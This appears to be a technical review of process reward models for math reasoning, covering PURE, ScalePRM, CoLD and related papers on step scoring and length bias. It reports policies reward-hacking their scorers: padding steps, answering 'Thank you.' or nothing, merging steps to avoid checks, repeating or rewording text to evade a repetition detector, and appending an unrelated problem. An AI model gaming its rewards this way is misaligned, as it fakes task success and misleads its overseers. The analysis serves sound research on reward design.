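*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should use the same rule as solution selection. Developers often rank solutions by their lowest step score, so the policy should learn to raise that score. The paper calls its method PURE.

Let *w* be the index of the lowest-scoring step. Under PURE, the return at step *t* is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

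Steps up to and including the worst one all get the worst step's score, since they led to it. Steps after it get nothing, because they don't affect the minimum. Adding good steps therefore cannot increase the return.

Training software normally computes sums, so Cheng and colleagues transform the scores in such a way that their sum approximates the minimum:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

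The fraction is a softmax weight that is larger for lower scores. The temperature *T* sets how strongly the weights favour the lowest score. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with T = 0.1, the calculation is as follows.

| Score | exp(−r/T) | Weight | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00012 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.00034 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.36788 | 0.9988 | 0.0999 |

The transformed rewards sum to about 0.101, compared with 1.8 for the raw scores. With T = 1, they would sum to 0.46, much closer to the mean of 0.6. The experiments used T = 0.1, which gave better results than 0.01 or 1.

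Since the result is only an approximate minimum, padding still has a small effect. Adding 100 filler steps scored at 0.99 to this solution raises the total from 0.101 to 0.113, and adding 1,000 raises it to 0.21. The incentive to pad is far weaker than under a sum, where each filler step adds 0.99.

A worked example from the paper shows how the sum can discourage a policy from solving the problem at all. The policy wrote three steps of planning followed by six steps of calculation, several of them wrong. The PRM's scale gives negative values to steps it considers wrong, and its rewards were roughly

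0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

Under the sum, the three planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six calculation steps have negative returns, so training would make the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. Even the fourth step, which the PRM scored at 0.90, has a return of −0.17 because of the mistakes that follow it. With the softmax weights (at T = 1 in this illustration), all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest return.

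In longer training, this led to solutions that only outlined a method. For one trigonometry problem, the policy listed seven steps such as "Apply Known Trigonometric Sum Identities or Results" without calculating anything. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to high scores for steps that look like planning. But in the nine-step example, the planning steps average 0.90, only slightly more than the 0.80 average for the two accepted calculation steps. Planning steps have an advantage mainly because they contain nothing that could be wrong, whereas calculation risks a negative score.

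Using the minimum is also a rather crude way to assign blame. With the exact minimum, the first seven steps of the example would all get −0.70, including the five that the PRM accepted. Training can correct this only by comparing many solutions, since a good opening step will also appear in solutions with a higher minimum.

### How long the minimum held

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 competition problems. They compared PRM rewards alone, rewards for right answers alone, and PRM rewards with an added reward for right answers on 10% of the problems.

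With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, both for the PRM alone and for the mixture. By update 80, average accuracy on five problem sets had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, both runs stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The sum and minimum runs used the same scores and policy, so the reward formula caused the early collapse.

The table gives average accuracy for the best saved version of each policy trained with the minimum.

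| Policy | Before training | PRM alone | Right answers alone | PRM + 10% right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer reward, and runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. The PRM-only run's one-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is doubtful, because the five accuracies listed for that policy average 48.3%. The mixture's highest result, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it solved 82.5% compared with 60% for the PRM alone. But the mixture also did best for the other two policies.

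The PRM-only figure of 49.3% comes from a version saved before the policy failed. Around update 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same happened in every run that used only the PRM. The minimum delayed the failure about tenfold but didn't prevent it.

### One huge step, or none at all

Later, the policy dropped steps instead of adding them. It began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response, and the PRM gave these responses high scores.

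Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the PRM's design. A causal network scores each step without seeing what follows, so its score cannot reflect that "Thank you." is the whole response. The phrase contains no mathematical error, so it can score well as the opening of a longer solution. The reward formula also contributes, because it takes the minimum step score, which is high when the only step scores well, and does not require an answer. Even a PRM that scored correctness perfectly could produce the same failure unless it also scored whether the solution was complete.

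Noise in the scores also makes the minimum favour solutions with fewer steps, as it does in best-of-N. A reward for right answers counteracts this, because an empty response never receives it. That may explain why having known answers for even 10% of the problems stabilized training.

Another failure came from the baseline. PURE compares each solution with others that the policy wrote for the same problem. In one version, Cheng and colleagues took the average reward per step in the other solutions and subtracted it at every step. If that average is *b*, the first step of an *n*-step solution with total reward *R* has an advantage of

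R − n × b

With R = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the advantage is 0.4 for a one-step solution, 0 for five steps and −0.5 for ten, although all three solutions have the same total. When b is positive, the policy gains by using fewer steps.

The PRM split solutions into steps at double line breaks, so the policy learned to leave those breaks out and write whole solutions as one very long step. In one example, it worked through a geometry problem without a double line break and gave the length of a line as √545 when it is 30. The PRM gave only one score for the whole text, so it could no longer check each step.

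This failure can occur even when the scores are unbiased. The team fixed it by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum allowed length, which is the same for every solution. The amount subtracted no longer depends on how a solution is divided into steps.

Rewarding right answers doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in the mixture, one policy collapsed at update 365. The answer check had rewarded some solutions that reached the right answer and then repeated themselves at length, and within five updates repetition dominated the policy's output. Treating highly repetitive solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat the same content in different words. The PRM didn't penalize the repetition because its training data contained no such text. A repeated correct step is still correct, so scoring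 steps only for correctness gives no basis for rejecting it.

### Averages can push in either direction

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that policies learned both to add and to drop steps when trained with a generative PRM that judges each step and then the whole solution. The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

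One of their reward formulas was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where *k* is the number of steps that the PRM accepts, *n* is the step count, and *y* is 1 if the final verdict is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. Of the four formulas that the team tested, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

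The direct gain from splitting is small. If the PRM rejects one step and still gives a positive final verdict, the reward is 0.979 with 19 steps and 0.990 with 39. But when all solutions in a group receive the same final verdict, this difference can have a strong effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the solutions get 0.979 and half get 0.990, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half were right and half were wrong.

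Even a perfect PRM would give a higher average to a solution with more correct steps around the same mistake, so the incentive here comes from the averaging formula. If the PRM accepts every step, *k*/*n* is already 1 and splitting steps brings no gain.

Another formula reinforced only the accepted steps of solutions judged correct and penalized only the rejected steps of solutions judged wrong. Step counts grew throughout training unless the team added a penalty for extra steps. Rahman and colleagues report that the PRM had trouble judging very long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. Under this formula, a failed solution with few rejected steps receives little penalty, so the policy could reduce its penalties by making solutions too long for the PRM to check. The verdicts themselves seem to depend on step count, and the formula rewards the policy for exploiting this. However,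 some of the added steps were trivial and correct, which would also lower the share of rejected steps.

A third formula, which the team adopted from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It gave each step a reward of +1 or −1 divided by the step count, and the policy learned to write its solutions as one step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step receives 1, while each step of a longer solution receives a fraction of that. This explanation is incomplete, because ten correct steps at 0.1 each also add up to 1.

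The difference arises because the method's normalization subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group. For example, a group might contain one correct solution whose single step gets a reward of 1 and another whose ten steps get 0.1 each. The eleven rewards average 0.18. After subtraction, the single step has 0.82, but the ten steps together have 10 × (0.1 − 0.18), or −0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers, but not their signs. PURE's per-step baseline has the same flaw. Dai and colleagues also divided by the number of lines, but their method didn't subtract a fixed average at every line.

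Among the methods that did not reward individual steps, the best used only the PRM's final verdict and checks on the solution's format. It reached 47.4% accuracy across six problem sets, compared with 43.9% for training on known right answers. The format checks were essential because, without them, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave the combined text the maximum score.

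### Rewards that cannot rise above zero

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the scores of two PRMs, an ordinary one and one trained to rank steps by Q-value. In both cases, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell. The solutions became long and so repetitive that a measure of repeated phrases came close to its maximum.

Their own model estimates *h*, the probability that a step is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is

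log(1 − h)

This reward is never positive. Its sum over a solution is the logarithm of the product of all the (1 − h) terms, and that product estimates the probability that the solution ends correctly. With h = 0.02 at every step, the total is −0.10 for five steps and −0.61 for thirty. Repeating a step cannot raise the total.

Training with this reward remained stable without known answers. The policy reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 72.0% for the Q-value model. Zhang and colleagues credit the way their model links each step to the final outcome. The explanation for the lack of repetition could be simpler: the reward is never positive. Training a policy on the logarithms of an ordinary PRM's scores would help to separate the two explanations, because that reward is also never positive.

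In principle, such a reward favours short solutions, as the product does in best-of-N. The model may have avoided collapsing into empty answers because it also learned from final outcomes, and an empty response doesn't look like a solution that ends correctly.

Some developers still penalize repetition directly. The August 2026 paper *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* warns that policies often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its remedy for one calculus problem is to prompt a language model to flag circular reasoning and to subtract 0.3 if a flagged solution also misses the exact answer. The penalty depends on the model recognizing repetition, and the rewording in PURE's runs shows how a policy can evade a detector.

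### The same formula with different scores

In most of these experiments, the reward formula changes while the scores stay the same. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* instead keeps the formula fixed and compares scores from two PRMs with the same architecture, trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to possible positions of the first mistake. Both served as rewards under PURE's minimum, with the same settings.

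Training with the supervised PRM collapsed much sooner, in fewer than 50 updates with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and after several hundred with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With rewards from the unsupervised PRM alone, both policies completed training without signs of failure. On Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs eventually failed, but the policies exploited them in different ways.

Since the formula was the same, the difference must come from the scores. The source of the labels may be the cause, but the training objectives differed too. The supervised PRM was trained to maximize the likelihood of the labelled first mistake. The unsupervised PRM's objective had an extra term that discouraged overly certain predictions, which could have left fewer extreme scores for a policy to exploit.

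PRMs trained on the same human labels can differ greatly in how long a policy can train on their scores before it fails. Cheng and colleagues also trained their PRM on PRM800K and used the minimum with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their policy lasted about 270 updates, compared with fewer than 50 in the later comparison. Their PRM started from a model specialized in mathematics, while the supervised PRM in the later comparison started from a larger general model.

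## 2025: Longer wording, formatting and step boundaries

If a PRM prefers wordy steps, a policy can also exploit it by writing the same steps at greater length. Researchers already knew of such a preference in reward models that score whole responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and found a strong correlation. But longer responses may also contain more useful content, so the correlation alone doesn't show that length itself raised the scores.

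### Scoring a step and its longer copy

In July 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs for this preference in *CoLD* (Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing) by comparing each step with a duplicated or reworded copy. For the reworded copies, they instructed the language model DeepSeek to expand each step slightly without changing its meaning or correcting any mistakes. DeepSeek also had to keep the number of steps the same, so step count can't explain a difference in scores. In one example, "Figure out r" became "Determine the value of r", while the calculation stayed the same.

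Zheng and colleagues plot the higher scores of the longer copies but give no average, so it is hard to tell whether the typical gain is closer to 0.01 or 0.1. The plot of uncorrected scores covers only reworded steps, so it doesn't show how much duplication contributes.

That matters because rewording can improve a step. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3% of the expanded sentences kept their meaning. If rewording changes the meaning of 4.7% of steps independently, a quarter of six-step solutions contain at least one such change. A sentence that keeps its meaning can still become easier to follow. PRM800K's labellers rejected steps that took pencil and paper to check, so by their standard, a PRM trained on their labels may be correct to score a version higher when it spells out more of the working.

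Duplicating a step's text adds no explanation, so a higher score from it would be better evidence of bias. But duplication could also help the PRM judge the step. A causal network processes the start of a step before the end, and a second copy lets it process the start again with the end in context. If this were the only effect, scores would rise for correct steps and fall for wrong ones, so a rise for both would mean the PRM was rewarding length.

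The bias could come from the training labels. Very short steps are more often wrong, so a PRM that can't evaluate the mathematics can use length as a cue. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that PRMs trained on noisy and unbalanced labels learn to reward fluency and local plausibility. That could explain a gain from rewording, but it is unlikely to explain one from duplication, which makes the text less fluent.

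### How CoLD corrects the score

Zheng and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct influence. The step S determines both its length L and its correctness C. Both of these influence the PRM's score P, as do other features N, such as fluency and the type of problem. A good PRM would rely on the path S → C → P, and the length bias runs along S → L → P. The size of the bias is the change in score when length changes but meaning and correctness don't:

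Bias(S) = r(S) − r(S at a different length)

Rewording text to change its length also changes its fluency, which belongs to N, so the measured difference includes both effects. Zheng and colleagues consider the influence of N comparatively small.

CoLD combines three corrections. The simplest is a penalty for each token:

r* = r − αℓ

Here ℓ is the step length in tokens. The main results use α = 0.0001, so a 100-token step loses 0.01.

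The next correction uses a bias estimator, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that reads the same text as the PRM and outputs a number *b*. The corrected score is r − λb, where r is the PRM's original score and λ sets the strength of the correction. Training pushes the correlation between the corrected score and step length towards zero, separately for correct and incorrect steps. A cross-entropy term keeps the corrected scores able to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. The estimator works with an existing PRM, and training the estimator took about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

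Joint training fits the PRM and the estimator together so that the product r × σ(b), where σ is the logistic function, matches the correctness labels. The PRM's loss grows if *r* correlates with length, and the estimator's loss shrinks if *b* does. To stop the estimator from judging the mathematics, the method randomly shifts each token's vocabulary ID by up to five places, which garbles the text but leaves its token count unchanged. Without this noise, accuracy on MATH-500 falls from 49.2% to 47.2% in the main test.

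With all the corrections in place, the step score becomes

r* = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − αℓ = σ(b) × (r − c) − αℓ

where *c* is a constant that the user chooses. A value of 1.1 worked well for all three policies in the main test. Suppose σ(b) is 0.25 for a short step and 0.33 for a long one, values similar to those in the paper's printed example. If r is 0.9, the extra length lowers the score by 0.016 before the token penalty. If r is 0.3, it lowers the score by 0.064. Doubtful steps therefore lose more from wordiness than good ones.

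The direction depends on *c*. With c = 0.7, which was best for one of the policies, a step with r = 0.9 gains 0.016 from the same extra length. The scale of *r* is also uncertain. The paper defines it as a number between 0 and 1, but the printed training loss passes r × σ(b) through the logistic function again, which makes sense only if *r* is unbounded. If *r* is unbounded at scoring too, c = 1.1 corresponds to an ordinary score of 0.75, and the estimator's correction favours longer wording for every step above that. Using *r* alone would be simpler, since joint training already reduces its correlation with length.

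A zero correlation between step length and score also doesn't guarantee fairness. If scores average 0.80 for steps of 20 tokens, 0.95 for 60 and 0.80 for 100, and each length is equally common, the correlation is zero even though scores depend on length. Joint training has another weakness because it computes the correlation over all steps together. If 30% of very short steps are wrong but only 10% of the rest are, even a PRM that never errs would give the short steps lower scores on average, and the loss would penalize it.

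### Best-of-16 with lengthened copies

For each problem, the main test takes eight solutions from a policy and adds a lengthened copy of each. The PRM then picks one of the sixteen, judging each by its lowest step score. The table compares an ordinary PRM, which the team trained on PRM800K, with the full version of CoLD. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school problems.

| Policy | MATH-500 accuracy | Length of selected solutions | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length of selected solutions |
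|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 44.8% → 49.2% | 555.7 → 313.2 | 71.0% → 73.8% | 324.6 → 202.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0% → 37.2% | 555.2 → 376.3 | 59.5% → 61.4% | 335.5 → 238.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% → 31.4% | 411.1 → 309.2 | 59.1% → 60.3% | 287.9 → 243.3 |

On MATH-500, CoLD gets 22 more problems right with the Llama policy, but only one more with MetaMath and five with MuggleMath. The gain doesn't simply depend on how strong the policy is. In further tests on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

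The shorter selections are limited evidence that the length bias was removed. A lengthened copy has the same answer as its original, so a PRM can switch from one to the other without affecting accuracy. Duplicating every step doubles a solution's length, so the selected length would halve if an ordinary PRM always chose the duplicate and a corrected one always chose the original. The actual fall with the Llama policy is 44%, and much of it could come from such switches. They could result from removing a bias towards long steps or from adding a bias towards short ones.

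Accuracy can improve only if the PRM picks a different one of the eight underlying solutions. A uniform bonus for longer wording wouldn't affect that choice, because every solution has a longer copy in the pool. Verbosity bias lowers accuracy in this test only if lengthening raises some solutions' scores more than others', or if some solutions were wordier from the start. The accuracy gains might also come from joint training, which changes the PRM.

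Adding and removing the components helps to separate these effects. The next table gives the results with the Llama policy on MATH-500.

| Components | Accuracy | Length of selected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | 495.1 |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 525.0 |
| Bias estimator + penalty | 48.0% | 370.4 |
| Joint training + estimator | 48.2% | 494.9 |
| Joint training + estimator + penalty | 49.2% | 313.2 |

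Joint training with the estimator accounts for 3.4 points of the 4.4-point accuracy gain but shortens the selected solutions by only 11%. Adding the token penalty shortens them by a further 37% and adds the remaining point. The penalty would favour the shorter of two equally good versions even if the PRM had no verbosity bias.

Joint training and the estimator achieve little with the other two policies without the penalty. For MetaMath, the selected length barely changes (552.6 against 555.2) and accuracy falls from 37.0% to 36.2%. For MuggleMath, accuracy rises by 0.2 points and length falls by 6%.

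Zheng and colleagues warn that a length penalty alone can reduce accuracy. For the Llama policy, one table in the revised paper lists 43.2% with the penalty alone, but the average beside it is consistent with 44.8%, which would mean no loss. The penalty alone lowers MuggleMath's accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.4 points and raises MetaMath's by 0.6.

With a strong penalty (α = 0.1) in the full method, accuracy on MATH-500 is 38.8% for the Llama policy, 25.0% for MetaMath and 21.4% for MuggleMath, well below the ordinary PRM in each case. At this setting, a difference of ten tokens changes a step's score by as much as the whole range from 0 to 1, so ranking solutions by their lowest step score mostly selects the one whose longest step is shortest.

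Even a mild length penalty has the side effect of favoring more frequent step breaks when a solution is scored by its minimum step score, because the penalty then depends on the length of a single step. Take a 240-token solution whose steps all have equal length and equal scores before the penalty. At α = 0.0001, splitting it into four steps of 60 tokens lowers the minimum by 0.006, while splitting it into twelve steps of 20 tokens lowers it by 0.002.

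Zheng and colleagues also found that an ordinary PRM sometimes did worse as the number of candidates grew, which they attribute to length bias. Any other scoring error could have the same effect, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a high score.

### Existing PRMs and ProcessBench

CoLD without joint training can correct a PRM that someone else has trained. Zheng and colleagues tested this on three PRMs (Math-Shepherd's, one from the Qwen team and one of the EurusPRM models) with two policies and two problem sets. The selected solutions became significantly shorter in all 12 combinations. Accuracy rose in six, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Only two of the accuracy changes were statistically significant, both gains for the Qwen PRM on MATH-500. The correction reliably shortens the solutions a PRM selects, but seldom improves accuracy unless the PRM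 itself is retrained.

On ProcessBench, the jointly trained PRM reached an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM, which started from the same base model and was also trained on PRM800K. This looks like good evidence that removing length bias helps a PRM find mistakes, because the benchmark contains no artificially lengthened steps.

But CoLD also makes the PRM stricter. On OlympiadBench, F1 rose from 50.7 to 56.0, while accuracy over all solutions rose only from 53.2% to 54.6%. These figures imply that CoLD locates between 46% and 51% of first mistakes, compared with 35.7% for the Qwen team's model, and accepts between 63% and 72% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3%. With a higher cutoff for calling a step correct, the Qwen team's model would also locate more first mistakes and accept fewer error-free solutions. Comparing the two at the same acceptance rate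 would show whether the length correction does more than make the model stricter.

### PRMs that prefer different lengths

In the MATH-500 tests, the existing PRMs all chose from the same pool of MetaMath solutions, but before any correction they selected solutions of very different lengths.

| PRM | Length of selected solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 324.0 | 43.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 381.3 | 32.6% |
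| CoLD's ordinary PRM (PRM800K labels) | 555.2 | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 648.8 | 36.4% |

The PRMs selected from the same pool of solutions, so the twofold difference in length must come from how they score length or something correlated with it. The PRM that selected the shortest solutions was also the most accurate, but Math-Shepherd's PRM selected the next shortest and was the least accurate. With MuggleMath as the policy, the lengths differed much less, ranging from 332 to 411.

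In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found similar differences when they used PRMs to guide beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. They compared two PRMs from the RLHFlow project that share a base model but were trained on solutions from different policies. With the same search budget, beam search consistently used more tokens with the PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions, nearly twice as many as with the one trained on Mistral solutions.

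Their training data differ in the same direction:

| | Mistral data | DeepSeek data |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| Tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a PRM learns to favour the lengths it saw in training. This is plausible, but the DeepSeek training steps are only 25% longer and the solutions 41% longer, well short of the doubling seen in the search. Beam search may amplify a small preference by applying it at every step. The two PRMs may also have learned to recognize different mistakes, and a PRM that rejects a quick wrong answer prolongs the search.

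One printed example fits that last explanation. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the Mistral-trained PRM stopped after four steps and 890 tokens with the answer 660, which contains a 6. Search with the DeepSeek-trained PRM took ten steps and 2,419 tokens and reached the correct answer, 2220. Most of the extra steps are short and test another candidate number, so the added length came from more steps rather than wordier ones. Each PRM gave the final line of its solution a score of 0.81.

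Liu and colleagues also give an example in which the longer step scores lower, the opposite of the pattern in CoLD. Two solutions to a problem about bags of gold coins both reach the correct answer, 203, but one ends with a 31-token step that scores 0.68 and the other ends with a 283-token step that scores 0.12. They present this as a bias related to step length.

However, the short step only states the answer, while the long one works out the total after the find and then the original number of coins before stating it. The other solution spreads the same work over three steps, which score 0.79, 0.51 and 0.68. A longer step has more places for a mistake, so some reduction is reasonable. But the three scores have a minimum of 0.51 and a product of 0.27, which is more than twice the 0.12 that the PRM gave the same reasoning as a single step. This is one example, and the wording differs somewhat,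 but it shows that scores could depend heavily on where a step ends.

A PRM can thus reward extra words in a step and still give a low score to a very long step. Both results would fit a PRM that gives its highest scores to step lengths common in its training data. DeepSeek's slight expansions stay within a normal range, while 283 tokens is about five times the average step in the DeepSeek data and six times that in the Mistral data. If this is right, a correction that assumes scores always rise with length will overcorrect the longest steps. The direction of the bias also varies between kinds of model. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini with a grading prompt underrates long steps.

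### Layout as a source of steps

PRMs usually score a solution at its double line breaks, so layout can create steps that contain no mathematics. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a solution that simplifies √242 opens with a sentence that announces the method and ends in "Here are the steps:". The double line break after this sentence makes it a step, and it scores 0.90. The remaining steps score 0.88, 0.84, 0.53 and 0.46. Including the opening sentence raises the mean from 0.68 to 0.72, lowers the product by 10% and leaves the minimum unchanged.

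The prompt can influence layout as well. Liu and colleagues prompted the Llama policies to put a numbered heading on each step if the problem needs three or more steps, and to answer briefly otherwise. They prompted the Qwen policies only to reason step by step. Differences in step scores between policies may therefore partly reflect their prompts.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues replaced every line break in the solutions with a space, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert double line breaks between logically complete steps. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team discarded any whose final answer changed. A PRM could therefore do well on ProcessBench and still misjudge the uneven steps that policies actually write, such as those in a solution that breaks after every line.

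None of these studies changes headings, list markers or formula typesetting while keeping the words and step boundaries fixed, so their evidence on formatting is mostly about line breaks.

### Cutting by tokens or by confidence

Other rules ignore the layout. One is to cut after a fixed number of tokens, which *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes to OmegaPRM, among others. All steps except the last then have the same length, so no step can score higher for being longer. But extra words still create more steps. If the rule cuts every 60 tokens, a policy that pads 60 tokens of reasoning to 120 produces two steps instead of one. A cut can also fall in the middle of a formula, leaving no complete claim to judge.

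AdaptiveStep divides a solution into steps where the policy's confidence was low, measured by the probability it gave each token. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 2% of tokens become cutting points, which makes the average step about 50 tokens long. Only 2.7% of the cutting points in their mathematics data are line breaks, while 21% fall inside mathematical expressions. For computer programs, the method produces an average of 5.69 steps per solution, and the solutions average 14.4 lines.

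This rule would handle padding differently from a fixed token count. Verbatim repetition is easy to predict, so it should add few cutting points, and a step and its copy would mostly remain one long step. Rewording is less predictable and could add more steps.

Liu and colleagues also compared scoring the same text at each PRM's usual points with scoring it at five random positions per solution. In each case, best-of-64 ranked solutions by their lowest score.

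| PRM | Usual scoring points | Accuracy there | Accuracy at five random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama base | low confidence | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral base | low confidence | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd | line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| Entropy-regularized PRM | line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

This comparison isolates the effect of scoring positions because the wording of the solutions stays the same. Moving the positions changes accuracy by at most about one point, and in one case raises it. Random positions also give every solution the same number of scores, so the minimum no longer depends on step count. That might have raised accuracy, but a PRM trained at line breaks is probably less reliable mid-sentence, and the two effects could cancel out. As in other best-of-N tests, the step scores may have changed even though accuracy stayed similar.

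*Believe Your Model* (2026), which measures a language model's confidence in its own reasoning and doesn't use a PRM, compared splitting the reasoning into steps at double line breaks with splitting it wherever the model was uncertain. Splitting at uncertain points produced such short steps that the researchers had to set a minimum length of 200. They preferred double line breaks for their own method because these keep paragraphs intact.

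### One text, three ways to cut it

Under any rule, splitting a fixed text into steps differently changes both the number of steps and their length. The number of factors in the product of step scores therefore changes along with any effect of step length on those scores.

Suppose a correct 240-token solution has four equal steps that each score 0.95. The table shows how cutting the same text into two or eight steps changes the product of the scores. It covers three cases, in which each doubling of step length leaves the logit difference unchanged, adds 0.5 to it, or subtracts 0.5 from it.

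| Steps | Tokens per step | Product: no length effect | Product: longer steps score higher | Product: longer steps score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

If longer steps score higher, cutting the text into eight steps lowers the product in two ways, because each step scores lower and there are more scores to multiply. If longer steps score lower, the higher scores of the short steps nearly offset the extra factors, so the product changes little however one cuts the text. A PRM with a strong length bias could then look almost neutral in a test that compares only products. The bias would still show in the minimum, which stays at 0.95 in all three rows if length has no effect and otherwise moves between 0.92 and 0.97.

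### Merging steps in the training data

The division into steps also affects what a PRM learns. In *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) observe that policies often write several steps in a row that add nothing new. They merge every *C* neighbouring steps into one, whether or not the steps are redundant, and give the merged step the label of its last part. They train the PRM on the longest merged steps first, then reduce *C* until it trains on the original steps. When scoring new solutions, the PRM judges single steps as usual.

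Merging pairs of steps from PRM800K raised average best-of-N accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points in all 12 combinations of base model, training loss and problem set. Merging larger groups was less reliable. With *C* = 4 and a loss that ranks steps by Q-value, the gain on GSM-Plus disappeared and accuracy on MATH-500 fell below that of ordinary training. Merging also adds training examples, so part of the improvement could come from more training rather than longer steps.

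Merging steps links length to correctness in the labels. Suppose an eight-step solution has its first mistake at step 8, where labelling stops. One of the eight original steps has a negative label, or 12.5%. After the steps are merged in pairs, one of four does, or 25%. The merged steps are twice as long and twice as likely to have a negative label, so a PRM could learn to give long steps lower scores. That would counteract a verbosity bias. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether their PRM scores short and long versions of a step more equally.

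Merging can have the opposite effect when labels continue after a mistake. Hu and colleagues explain their method with a seven-step solution in which only steps 4 and 7 are wrong. With *C* = 3, steps 4 to 6 become one step, which gets a positive label because step 6 is right. The PRM then learns to accept a long step that contains a mistake. With *C* = 4, steps 1 to 4 become one step, and the negative label from step 4 also covers the three correct steps before it.

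*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges at most two steps at a time because it is hard to find a consistent rule for combining more labels. Four steps, for example, might include one positive, two negative and one neutral label.

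## 2025 to 2026: Measuring scores from the first step to the last

Training labels can lead a model to use step position and length, but how much it does so can only be measured from its scores. *LUCID* is the largest comparison of such scores with expert labels by step position. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026 version), a prompted language model and not a trained PRM, to rate 594,690 steps from 90,340 PRM800K solutions. The model received the earlier steps of each solution and judged the current step as sound or unsound.

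### A rater that grows stricter

The table groups the steps by relative position. For each group, it shows the share of steps that the experts labeled sound, the share that GPT-5-mini labeled sound, and the difference in percentage points.

| Relative position | Steps | Experts | GPT-5-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% | +2.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
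| 0.4 to 0.6 | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% | −10.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% | −17.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% | −32.2 |

The experts' rate varies by only 2.6 points, perhaps because labelling stops at the first mistake. GPT-5-mini's rate falls by 32.5 points.

The five groups don't contain the same solutions. The last group has fewer steps than there are solutions, so at least 46% of the solutions have no step in it. This would happen if steps are numbered from 0, because a solution then needs at least five steps for its last step to reach position 0.8. The late steps would then come only from longer solutions, which tend to belong to harder problems, and GPT-5-mini may be stricter on those problems at every step. Comparing early and late steps within the same solutions would settle whether this contributes to the trend. It is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since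 the rate already falls steadily through the middle groups.

GPT-5-mini also sorted the steps into six types, and its ratings became stricter from the first fifth to the last for every type, not just computations. Restatements went from 9.7 points too lenient to 43.9 too strict, and verification steps from 13.7 too lenient to 30.2 too strict. Steps that set up the problem changed least, from 2.6 points too lenient to 12.0 too strict.

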